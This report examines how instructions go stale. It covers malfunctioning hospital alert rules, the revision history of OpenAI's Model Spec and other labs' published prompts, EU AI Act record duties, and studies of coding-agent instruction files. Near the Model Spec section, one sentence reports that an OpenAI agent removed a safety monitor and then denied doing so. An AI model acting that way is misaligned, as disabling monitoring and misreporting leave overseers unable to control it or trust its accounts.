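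The failure was hard to notice because it developed slowly. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them in their first year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell as some patients stopped taking the drug and others started. Over the whole period, about 29% of the expected alerts were missing. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

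That discovery led the team to draw graphs for all 201 active alerts, and the one for lead tests in two-year-olds stood out. Somebody had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without filling in any values. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the alert never appeared. That person had probably meant to change a different rule. Testing at the time would have covered only that rule, and the hospital had no regression test to check the others.

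The team also had trouble finding out what had happened. The hospital's specialists were supposed to record every edit by hand, but their log showed no change to the lead rule since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but a fault in it made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits. The researchers eventually had to restore backup tapes from before and after the failure. Someone who maintained the rule had removed the stray conditions in 2011, also without recording it.

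The other two failures were much easier to notice. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. When the drug classification service failed, the software suggested antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking them. Users complained almost at once, but finding and fixing the cause took several weeks.

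Staff readily notice a nonsensical message but have little reason to notice a missing one. Doctors who remembered the thyroid test without a reminder would have protected their patients but, like Goglia's mechanics, given nobody a reason to look at the rule. The counts of missing alerts overstate the number of patients affected because the software can show the same alert several times for one patient.

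### How common these failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least yearly. Eighteen had seen malfunctions caused by software upgrades, and the same number by changes to codes or data fields. Only two were very confident that their checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident. The survey shows that the problem extends beyond Boston, but not how widespread it is, because people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

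The Boston hospital had built its own record system, but most American hospitals buy theirs. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues therefore studied a purchased system in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017). They checked five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, that uses Epic's system. They found 21 suspicious patterns, of which four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. Neither the hospital's analysts nor the system's users had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

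One of these alerts reminded staff to record the height of patients with blood cancers, which is needed to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped firing in 2014, and the researchers found that the department named in the rule was no longer active in the system. Another prompted staff to give a flu vaccine before discharge. Analysts switched it off after each flu season, and twice they forgot to switch it back on.

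The data covered 8,300 alert-months (one alert running for one month). Four malfunctions in that time equal about 1.2 a year for a hospital with 200 alerts, or about 3.8 if all nine unexplained patterns were malfunctions too. Even the higher figure would miss any rule that had been wrong from the start, because its count would show no change.

Rules that are wrong from the start are common. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites, apparently including some of those from Boston. In 37 cases the rule had never worked properly, and in 31 it had worked at first and then failed. Mistakes in designing or building the rule caused 25 cases. The causes closest to staleness accounted for 16, about a quarter of the total. In ten of these, nobody had added a new code or term to the rule. In the other six, the values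 the rule relied on had changed, as would happen if a hospital started storing weights in kilograms while a rule still expected pounds.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and reviews of alert counts revealed 17. In 33 cases alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and in 18 they failed to appear. The true gap may be smaller, because most of the cases came from interviews, and people can describe only the failures they know about. The researchers also lacked the data to measure how much the malfunctions had harmed patients.

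More recent studies of narrower areas have found similar faults. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults involving the way a patient takes a drug. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight in a single blood-pressure alert that researchers were monitoring for a clinical trial. Most were design or construction errors, and doctors' comments and reviews of patients' charts were the most helpful in finding the causes.

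Hospitals could use software to monitor the counts, but this produces many false alarms. Kassakian and colleagues tried standard statistical tests on the 154 alerts with a steady enough history. The tests flagged 18 of the 19 that an expert picked out by eye, but also 44 that the expert considered normal, and someone would have to investigate each one. The Boston team recommended acting earlier, by retesting existing rules after every related change and by using tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it. OSHA's management-of-change rule follows the same principle.

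### Adapting and executing literally

A skilled worker can compare an instruction with the job at hand and see that they no longer match. Rule-based software checks a record only against the conditions somebody wrote, so the amiodarone rule could not detect that code 7099 was the same drug. The worker's judgment prevents much harm, but it varies from person to person and can be wrong, as at Texas City. Software doesn't improvise, so it avoids that kind of mistake, but it repeats any fault in a rule for every patient the rule covers.

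People and software also leave different evidence. The hospital's software applied the same rule identically every day, so researchers could reconstruct years of failures from the daily counts. Mechanics who worked around a wrong picture left no such record, so an investigator would have to ask them. Correcting the software took one edit, which restored the amiodarone alert for every patient, but a corrected manual still has to reach each mechanic, and some of them also have to change a habit.

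For people, the most useful controls are an easy way to report faults, an owner who responds to them, and regular checks that the text matches the work. For rule-based software, they are regression tests, a list of what each rule depends on, and a count of how often each rule applies. Experiments can test which of these controls AI agents need.

Hospitals need both sets, because their staff work alongside the software. In Boston, the people using the alerts often knew something was wrong, but the developers and patient safety leaders mostly did not.

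## How AI developers version, revise and retire their specifications and prompts

Anyone can look up online when some of the texts that direct AI models changed, whereas the researchers in Boston had to restore backup tapes to find out when somebody had changed a hospital alert. OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec, and Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts. These public records are good evidence of when a text changed, but weaker evidence of who approved the change and which models received it.

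### How OpenAI changes its Model Spec

OpenAI said in March 2026 that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Most revisions start from public feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, changes in safety policy, or new products and capabilities. Dozens of people have contributed text. People from research, engineering, safety, legal and other departments give input, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version.

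Letting everyone propose changes fits Hale and Borys's advice that people who work with rules should help update them. Approval is harder to judge. At the EPA's laboratory in Georgia, one named manager signs each procedure and is accountable for it. A large group may catch more mistakes, but each member can assume that somebody else has read the difficult parts. OpenAI does not publish who approved a particular edit, so an outsider can't tell whether the team that wanted it also had the deciding vote.

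OpenAI tries to write text that will stay accurate for a long time. It calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out details, such as training recipes, that may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The EPA laboratory learned the value of this when reorganisations made the job titles in its procedure wrong. A procedure stays accurate for longer if it refers to "the official responsible for document control" instead of giving the official's current title.

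Versioning is the strongest part of OpenAI's system. Each release has its own dated web page, and OpenAI keeps the source text in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, along with an archive of every released version from the second (12 February 2025) onward. An early copy of the repository's front page shows only three commits, or saved sets of changes, so OpenAI was evidently publishing finished versions there and keeping the drafts and discussions private.

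OpenAI's Model Spec is in the public domain, so other organisations can copy it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article written with AI assistance, recommends it as a template even for teams that don't use OpenAI's models. Such copies are uncontrolled, so a company that copied the style rules in September 2026 would have to notice for itself that OpenAI dropped most of them in October.

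### Five revisions in just over a year

The table lists the revisions from September 2025 to October 2026. The first four come from OpenAI's release notes, and the last comes from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that reproduces such notes.

| Date | Days since previous revision | Main additions and changes | Main removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | – | Fixed rules ranked above OpenAI's own system messages; principles for agents | Old style of refusal, replaced by one meant to be more helpful |
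| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Signs of delusion and mania; emotional reliance on the model; authority of tool outputs | None listed |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Principles for users under 18 | None listed |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Relationships with teenage users; false premises; the model's own limits | Guidance for models without reasoning |
| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Reorganisation around five values; context, memory and human oversight | Most detailed style guidance |

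The eight-month gap is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of keeping the text zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. During those months the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others. If the text was three months ahead in mid-December and intended behaviour kept changing at a steady pace, the models would have caught up by mid-March, and the text would have been five months behind by mid-August. Much of the Model Spec presumably needed no change, since rules such as the ban on helping to build biological weapons apply to every model. OpenAI may also have made small edits that it didn't list.

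AI companies have sometimes released products before publishing the rules for them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can take actions on websites, in July 2025 and published its principles for agents in September. These covered staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects, such as deleted files. By contrast, OSHA's rule for chemical plants requires revised procedures to be in place before start-up. OpenAI may have had an internal version of its principles by the launch, but users and developers waited about eight weeks for the published one.

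The October 2026 revision looks like the largest of the five. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. Many sections had moved, but the highest-level commitments had not changed and the order in which instructions take priority was fundamentally the same.

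The Model Spec's section on controlling and communicating side effects, which may be its most important part for an agent, used to be a root-level rule, which no user or developer can override. The changelog lists its change to a user-level principle, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. This change is easy to miss because the release note that Releasebot reproduces mentions only that OpenAI "revises guidance" on side effects, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the announcement, mentions expanded guidance.

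Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, although he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus identified no functional difference, given what users could already authorise. A company that had relied on the rule being fixed when it gave an agent access to its files would still want to know about the change. It would need to read the changelog or compare the versions itself, because summaries of revisions tend to omit changes in a rule's rank.

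The new section on context applies to stored memory. According to KIberblick, a model should weigh the benefit of using a memory against risks such as the memory being out of date. It should not save a one-off request as a lasting preference, or claim to have deleted something when it doesn't know whether it has. Preferences inferred from past conversations must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when a payee's bank details have changed.

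These rules are sensible, but they depend on the model's judgement in each conversation. If memory entries included a date and a source, the model could use them to make that judgement.

### Removing rules that models have outgrown

Most of the early revisions added text, but in August 2026 OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models". A reasoning model works through a problem in a chain of thought, usually hidden from the user, before answering. Earlier models often began answering at once, so OpenAI had to instruct them to write out their reasoning.

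In its March post, OpenAI gave an example of advice that newer models no longer needed. A section called "Be clear and direct" advised earlier models to show their work before answering a problem that required calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs.

OpenAI did not identify the guidance it removed in its August release note. The advice on showing work fits the description well, but the match is an inference. If it is right, OpenAI removed the advice 146 days after publicly explaining that it was unnecessary. OpenAI may have deleted it earlier, since it described the advice in the past tense in March.

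The wait may have been justified because the advice, though obsolete for new models, still applied to older ones that do not reason before answering. OpenAI retired one of these, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled another, GPT-4.5, for retirement on 27 June. A factory with an old pump and a new one solves the same problem by writing on each procedure which pump it covers. An organisation whose agents run on several models could similarly list, beside each instruction, the models that need it.

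Unlike a refund rule, which becomes wrong when the company changes its terms, an instruction that compensates for a model's weakness becomes unnecessary when the model improves, and nobody gets a notice of that. The easiest way to find out is to remove the instruction in a test and see whether the results get worse, which an operator could do each time it changes models.

### The retirement of style rules

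The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, included a section of default guidance on formatting and delivery, covering bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations. OpenAI expanded the section's principles and examples in September 2025. Thirteen months later, it retired most of its detailed style guidance because it thought style should adapt to what people prefer. Some of the September additions may therefore have lasted little more than a year.

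Stronger defaults remained in place. Newsroom America reports that the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

The revision also removed or reduced text on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. The last two had been whole sections that only an explicit instruction could override. Mowshowitz objects to the label "style" because, he argues, loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a model needs such a section, but the label matters because a reviewer who sees "style guidance removed" will look less closely than one who sees "section on loving humanity reduced". Chemical plants have the same problem with their exemption for replacements in kind, since a change that somebody describes as minor skips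 most of the review.

A developer can also keep making decisions about a behavior after retiring its public rule on it. In January 2026 OpenAI changed a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On the day it retired the style guidance, it updated the free version of GPT-6 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. These may be good decisions, but the release notes cover each in a sentence or two, without the wording of the instruction or the training behind it.

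OpenAI retires models more carefully than it retires rules. It gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before withdrawing its o3 model and 30 days' notice before withdrawing GPT-4.5. When it withdrew GPT-5.1, it named the model that each existing conversation would move to. Its November 2026 notice on GPT-5.6 gives a target date of 23 December and lists the customers who will keep access. It announced the August rule removal in half a sentence, on the day it took effect.

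Advance notice would help developers who have written prompts to counteract a model's default behavior. Suppose a company tells its agents to avoid bullet points because the model uses too many. If OpenAI's next model no longer overuses them, the instruction becomes unnecessary and may push the agents to write long paragraphs where a list would be clearer.

### Scoring old models against new rules

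Model Spec Evals, the test behind the compliance scores Guo and Wolfe reported, uses a small number of representative scenarios to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI compares compliance section by section across models released over time.

OpenAI believes the results show genuine and broad improvement, with a small effect from judging older models by newer policies. A made-up example shows how that effect works. Suppose 10% of the scenarios test rules that OpenAI wrote after it had trained an older model. The model passes 80% of the other scenarios but only 50% of these, so its score is

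0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

If an older model passes 77% of all the tests and a newer one passes 85%, the newer model appears to be eight points better. Three of those points come from the change in the rules, because the older model would have scored 80% on the rules it was trained to follow.

Deletions can distort a comparison too. If a fifth of the scenarios concern style and a model passes 95% of those and 80% of the rest, it scores 83%. Without the style scenarios, it scores 80%, although its behaviour is the same. Scoring every model twice, against the specification in force when OpenAI released the model and against the current one, solves this problem. The archive of old versions makes this possible if somebody also keeps the old scenarios.

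A test that covers many rules with only a few scenarios each can miss violations. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of the conversations where it applies, a single scenario run once will miss the problem about 90% of the time. The test is therefore better at showing the general trend than at confirming that the model follows any particular rule.

When training has taught a model something that contradicts the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the text. Changing the text is sometimes right, as when the US Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to make its start-up procedures match actual conditions. But a developer can also raise its compliance score by loosening its rules, so anyone comparing two scores needs to know which rules changed in between and why.

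### What Anthropic, xAI and Google publish

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. It replaced a much shorter list of principles from 2023, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic calls the new text a work in progress that it expects to revise, and warns that parts of it will probably look mistaken in retrospect. The constitution also takes precedence over Anthropic's more specific guidelines for Claude. This helps protect against staleness, because Claude should follow the constitution when it conflicts with a guideline that has become wrong.

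A long essay is harder to maintain than a list of numbered rules. Changing one paragraph can alter how a reader or a model understands another, and a reviewer can't easily trace an unwanted behaviour to one clause. The publication date is also a poor guide to when the text began to influence the model, as shown by the document Weiss extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 weeks earlier.

Anthropic's public record is fuller for system prompts, though some versions are unpublished. Anthropic lists the prompts for its Claude apps by model and date, so anyone can compare two published versions line by line.

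xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub since May 2025, when it blamed an unauthorised edit for a series of off-topic replies. The site stores each change with its date, which makes reversals such as those of July 2025 easy to follow. It can't prove that the published file is the one running on xAI's servers.

Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app describe the kinds of output the app should avoid. A user can compare a bad answer with the guidelines, but they are not the text the model received.

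Microsoft joined these companies in September 2026 with its own rulebook, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The documents differ so much partly because no common standard exists. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write a model spec and proposed their own.

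### Detailed rules and broad values

Detailed rules give a developer more text to maintain, but OpenAI defended them in its March post. It argued that a clear public rule lets people tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or a deliberate choice. An instruction to "be helpful and safe" leaves the model to decide, for example, which requests to refuse, and gives the public nothing specific to dispute. OpenAI doubts that greater intelligence would solve this, because people disagree about the trade-offs themselves. It also values published rules as a limit on its own conduct, since it can change them only openly.

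Rules also make up for missing context, since a model rarely knows who is asking, what they will do with the answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) accepted that a model could in theory work out some defaults from higher principles, but considered this impractical during a conversation and less predictable for users.

The first argument for broad values is that they can guide a model in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI itself used this argument in October 2026, when it wrote that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broader lesson than the rule's author intended. For example, if developers train a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's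 interest, the model may learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

Both companies combine specific rules with broader values. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI still has many specific rules under its five values. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as a description of character, and thinks the gap may have widened. His main criticism of the October revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers. The five values often conflict, so examples are most useful to readers and models when they cover close cases. OpenAI's March post also describes a good example as one that often lies near an important decision boundary.

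Broad principles reduce upkeep. If a specification has 200 detailed rules and they go out of date at about 7% a year, the rate for the Spanish medical recommendations, about 14 will need correcting each year. If 20 broad principles could do the same job and went out of date at 1% a year, one would need correcting every five years.

However, somebody still has to decide what "act with care" means when a customer asks an agent to cancel an order that has already shipped. The developer builds that decision into training examples, grader instructions and test scenarios, which can also become outdated. Behaviour can then change without any change to the published principle or its version history. A developer that moves from rules to values therefore needs to version its examples and tests as carefully as it used to version its rules.

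Companies that run agents have less freedom to choose between broad principles and specific instructions. Broad principles can cover an agent's manners and its handling of unusual requests, but an agent cannot use good judgement to work out that the refund period fell from 30 days to 14. Facts like that need a specific, dated instruction with an owner.

### Gaps in the public record

A developer's account of its own process is good evidence of what it intends, but much weaker evidence that staff follow the process when a release is late. BP's managers had a policy requiring a review of every change to a start-up procedure, but the policy did not ensure that those reviews happened. OpenAI has not published how many proposals its reviewers reject, how long approval takes or how often someone skips a step. An outside auditor could find this out by sampling edits and asking for the paperwork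 on each.

OpenAI also doesn't name a version of the Model Spec in its release notes for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) or GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), though the notes describe the models' strengths. Astra came out less than three weeks after the October revision, so its training may have followed the new text, an older one or a draft between the two. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a line to each release note that names the version used in training.

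OpenAI also acknowledged in the 2025 version that the public Model Spec may leave out details, but maintained that it is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. In October 2026, OpenAI repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. Constantin reports that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

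### Record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

Publishing a specification is mostly voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires some records. Its most detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 11, a provider must draw up technical documentation before putting such a system on the market and keep it up to date. The required contents, listed in an annex, include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the main design choices and the reasons for them, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes over the system's life. Neither the article nor the annex mentions prompts, but a prompt that determines how an agent ranks applicants would seem to be a design choice.

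Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. Article 17 requires a quality management system that clearly assigns responsibilities and includes written procedures for managing modifications, testing the AI system and keeping records. Article 17's requirements resemble the rules for device manufacturers, and they would cover a prompt edit if it modifies the AI system.

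Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, but Article 19 requires it to keep the logs for a minimum of only six months, unless other law requires longer. If a rejected applicant complains after a year, the provider should still have the documentation, but it may have lawfully deleted the log showing what the agent did, which was the only link between the decision and the prompt in force at the time. Storing the prompt with each decision, as American drug makers do with batch instructions, helps only if the provider keeps both for as long as anyone can challenge the decision.

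The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had a lighter duty to document those models and keep the documentation current.

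Most agents are not high-risk systems, so a voluntary standard may matter more for them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can seek to be certified to it. Its clause on documents closely follows the one in ISO 9001. Other controls cover technical documentation and event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while the system is in use. The organisation chooses how long to keep old versions, and the standard sets no interval for rereading a prompt.

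## What repository studies show about the upkeep of prompts and instruction files

Most teams decide for themselves how often to reread their prompts, since there is no set interval. Coding teams leave a record of what they decide because the repository that holds their code and instruction files stores every commit with its date. Researchers can see when somebody added or deleted a line and whether the folders it mentions still exist.

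Instruction files are now common. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and recently active projects on GitHub in October 2026. About 26% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, as did 60% of the 89 most popular projects. Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 598 kept separate content in each, so someone could correct one file and leave the other unchanged. Most of the rest avoided this by making one file point to the other.

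### How often teams edit the files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source repositories where coding agents had already contributed. Teams had changed 67% of the CLAUDE.md files after creating them, and about 60% of the AGENTS.md files and the equivalent files for GitHub Copilot. The median gap between edits was about one day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files and three days for Copilot's. The researchers classified 100 later edits by hand, and 92 of them added, reworded or deleted an instruction. The two people classifying the edits disagreed about 34 of them, and a third person settled those cases.

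Private companies seem to do much less upkeep. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies, about half of which had any AI configuration files. Developers had never modified 73.8% of these files after first saving them.

Other studies give figures in between. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found that 38% of the files in its open-source sample had never changed. Zarzycki also cites a study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues in which half of the AGENTS.md files had never changed.

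| Study | What it counted | Never changed after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | All root instructions in a popular, active project, taken together | 18% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Single files in open-source projects that use agents | 33% to 41%, depending on the tool |
| Ghimire and Damian | Single files in open-source projects, over a median of 67 days | 38% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of every kind in private repositories, over 14 months | 74% |

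Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The company figure includes the main instruction file, settings files, command templates and descriptions of specialised agents. If a repository's team edits the main file every week but never changes its three command templates, Zarzycki would count one maintained set of instructions, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues would count four files, 75% of them never modified.

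Files in the studies also had different amounts of time to change. The company data end in February 2026, so developers had only weeks to edit a file from that January. Zarzycki took the latest snapshot and included only projects with activity in the previous 90 days, which favours teams that make edits. Company developers may still neglect their files more than open-source developers do, but these figures can't show how much more.

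Frequent edits also don't show that anyone has reviewed the whole file. A team that adds a line every week has an actively maintained file by all these measures, even if nobody has reread the rest for a year.

### Growth without deletion

Most edits make the files longer. Of the 100 edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues classified, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded them and 19 deleted some. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, and the median number of words deleted was below 15 for every kind of file.

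*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions instead of whole files. Its 1,867 repositories came from the list that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues compiled, so the two studies are not independent. Chakrabarti's software split every version of a file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which gave 247,694 instruction histories. In a check on 50 pairs of versions, all of the software's matches were correct, and it found 93% of the true matches.

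The number of instructions in a file more than tripled, on average, over its recorded history. A minority of fast-growing files raised that average. The median file grew by only 35% before its first wholesale rewrite or the end of its history. About 27% of the repositories with several versions ended with fewer instructions than they started with.

About two-thirds of instruction disappearances happened in rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file. The median rewrite deleted 52 instructions and added 12. In 52 files with long enough histories to compare, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the first rewrite and 4.8% after it. Some rewrites evidently cut too much, since 60% of the instructions that developers later added back had been removed in a rewrite.

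Outside these rewrites, an instruction is most likely to be deleted soon after somebody writes it. Chakrabarti modelled the probability that a commit deletes an instruction of age *a*, measured in commits, as

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

with s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. The first commit after an instruction is added therefore has a 5.8% chance of deleting it, and this chance halves about every three commits. Multiplying the chances of survival, (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) and so on, gives 74.5%. About three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted one at a time.

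The falling chance of deletion greatly affects how long a file gets. Suppose a team adds five instructions with every commit. If the chance of deletion stayed at 5.8%, the average instruction would last about 17 commits and the file would level off at about 86 instructions. Because the chance falls, about three-quarters of the added instructions stay permanently, and the file keeps growing until somebody rewrites it.

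Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why an instruction exists and becoming afraid to remove it. A model based on an alternative explanation, that bad instructions are removed quickly and the survivors deserve to stay, fitted the data worse. He also found that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. That fits his explanation, though it could also mean that developers are reluctant to delete a colleague's work. In either case, old instructions have had the most time to go stale and are the least likely to be removed.

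Ghimire and Damian describe a survey of 99 practitioners in which Cai and colleagues found that people changed agents' rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

### Missing reasons

Traceability requires a link from an instruction to its reason, and most instructions in these files don't have one. Zarzycki used Claude models to divide the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. On average, 74% of a project's directives had no stated reason. While 83% of projects gave at least one reason, only 11% cited an incident or other evidence for a rule.

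Chakrabarti found a reason in only 0.9% of instructions. He searched each one for phrases such as "because" and "so that", which misses reasons worded differently or given in the next sentence. Zarzycki used models to read longer statements in context, which could find more reasons but could also produce false positives. He compared the models' work with his own reading of 60 statements, and their subject areas matched his only 43% to 50% of the time. He did not check how well they identified reasons. The true share is therefore uncertain, though both methods suggest that most instructions have no stated reason. A determined maintainer might find some reasons in commit messages.

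If nobody recorded why an instruction was added, testing whether it is still needed is hard. Two instructions may prevent the same mistake, so removing either one does no harm but removing both brings the mistake back. A complete test would have to try every combination. The median file in Chakrabarti's study ended with 39 instructions, which makes 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations. A team could test a few likely groups instead, but checking whether a recorded reason still applies takes less work.

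Chakrabarti tested this by having one model maintain a prompt for another. The maintainer had to infer hidden requirements, such as a word limit, from vague complaints about the other model's answers. In one version, it could add a comment to each instruction to record the failure that led to it. Software removed the comments before the second model read the prompt. After 51 rounds, prompts with comments had 1.4% more instructions than the reference prompts, and those without had 211% more. Both kinds met 44% of the hidden requirements.

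The reference prompts had only two or three instructions, far fewer than a real file with 39. A smaller test used instruction files from 11 real repositories, with comments that a model reconstructed from each project's history. The maintainer deleted 6% of the instructions without the comments and 17% with them, and agents followed more of the instructions tested after the deletions made with comments. Chakrabarti still advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting instructions that matter for safety, because a maintainer can misjudge whether a reason still holds.

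### References that no longer match the code

Software can check some instructions without information about why they were written. If a file directs an agent to a function called `runDAGs`, a program can search the code for that name. Treude and Baltes (2026) applied an existing checker for human documentation to 612 instruction files from 356 randomly chosen repositories in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. The checker searched for names that were in the code when the file was first saved but had since disappeared. It found at least one such name in 82 repositories, or 23.0%.

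Treude and Baltes treat this as a sign that the method works rather than as a precise rate. One of them inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 stale, 12 false alarms and six unclear. Some false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The checker also missed every reference that developers added after the first version of the file, which lowers the estimate.

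Ghimire and Damian used a program to check 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, such as "API handlers live in src/server/routes/", against the files that existed in 3,346 open-source projects in early 2026. The program could not find 5.3% of the paths. Many of these were examples or folders on a user's own computer, so they reviewed a random sample of 180 and found that 42% were real errors. Multiplying the two percentages gives an error rate of 2.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 2.6%. README files, which describe a project to people, had a similar rate of 3.5%.

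They also followed 44,732 claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 1,151 went stale because somebody moved or deleted the file or folder they mentioned. Developers corrected or removed 61% of these stale claims, usually in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% were still there at the end, a median of 59 days after they had become wrong. Developers are most likely to remember an instruction when they move the folder it mentions, and few go back to fix it later.

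Where researchers could date the change, half of the stale claims had become false within 20 days of being written. This may be because projects reorganise their code a lot around the time they write an instruction file. But the study followed most claims for less than two months, so it would have found mainly early failures anyway, and the figure is weak evidence of how long instructions last.

### How a low error rate leaves many files wrong

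The 23.0% from Treude and Baltes and the 2.2% from Ghimire and Damian are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of repositories and the second a share of claims. Treude and Baltes also counted individual references, and only 230 of 18,048 (1.27%) were stale.

Even when each claim in a file is unlikely to be wrong, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. The median project in Ghimire and Damian's study had nine path claims. If 2.2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among nine claims is 1 − 0.978⁹, or 18%. With 50 claims, it would be 67%.

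Stale references cluster in some projects. The repositories that Treude and Baltes studied averaged about 51 references. If each repository had that many and errors were independent, an error rate of 1.27% would leave 48% of repositories with at least one stale reference. The actual share was less than half that, because a few repositories had many (up to 20) and most had none. A fleet operator with 100 instruction files may therefore do better to find the ten worst than to reread them all equally often.

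About 1% of path claims went stale each month. If that rate continued and nobody made corrections, about 66% of files with nine claims would have at least one stale claim after a year. If developers corrected 61% of stale claims immediately and never corrected the rest, the share would be about 34%. Both figures are based on a short period of observation, but they show how much a team gains by updating instructions in the same commit as the code.

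### Rules that were wrong from the first day

Some instructions never matched the code. Ghimire and Damian looked for rules about which parts of a program may use which others, such as "do not import `encoding/json` in business code". They used a keyword search and a language model to find the rules and translate them into a form that a program could check. One of the researchers reviewed every translation, and the program then tested 184 rules from 115 projects.

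The program flagged 51 rules that the code already broke on the day they were written. Human reviewers confirmed 33, or 18% of the total, and rejected the others, mostly because the program had misread a rule or missed an exception. The real share may be higher, because the reviewers also found five broken rules in a sample of 40 that had seemed to hold. If that sample is typical, the share would be about 27%. By contrast, the program found only four rules that held at first and were broken later.

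In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Several of these rules seem to describe the program the team wanted. One project told agents not to use a design library that it was "actively removing" when 132 imports of it remained, a number that had fallen to 74 by the time of the study. The rule was sound guidance for new code, though it didn't describe the existing code accurately.

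Like most of the faulty hospital alerts, these rules were wrong from the start rather than outdated, so checking them against the code before approval would catch them sooner than a periodic review. If a rule describes a goal, its author can state the exceptions and say which code the agent should bring into line. The agent then doesn't have to choose between its instructions and the surrounding code that conflicts with them.

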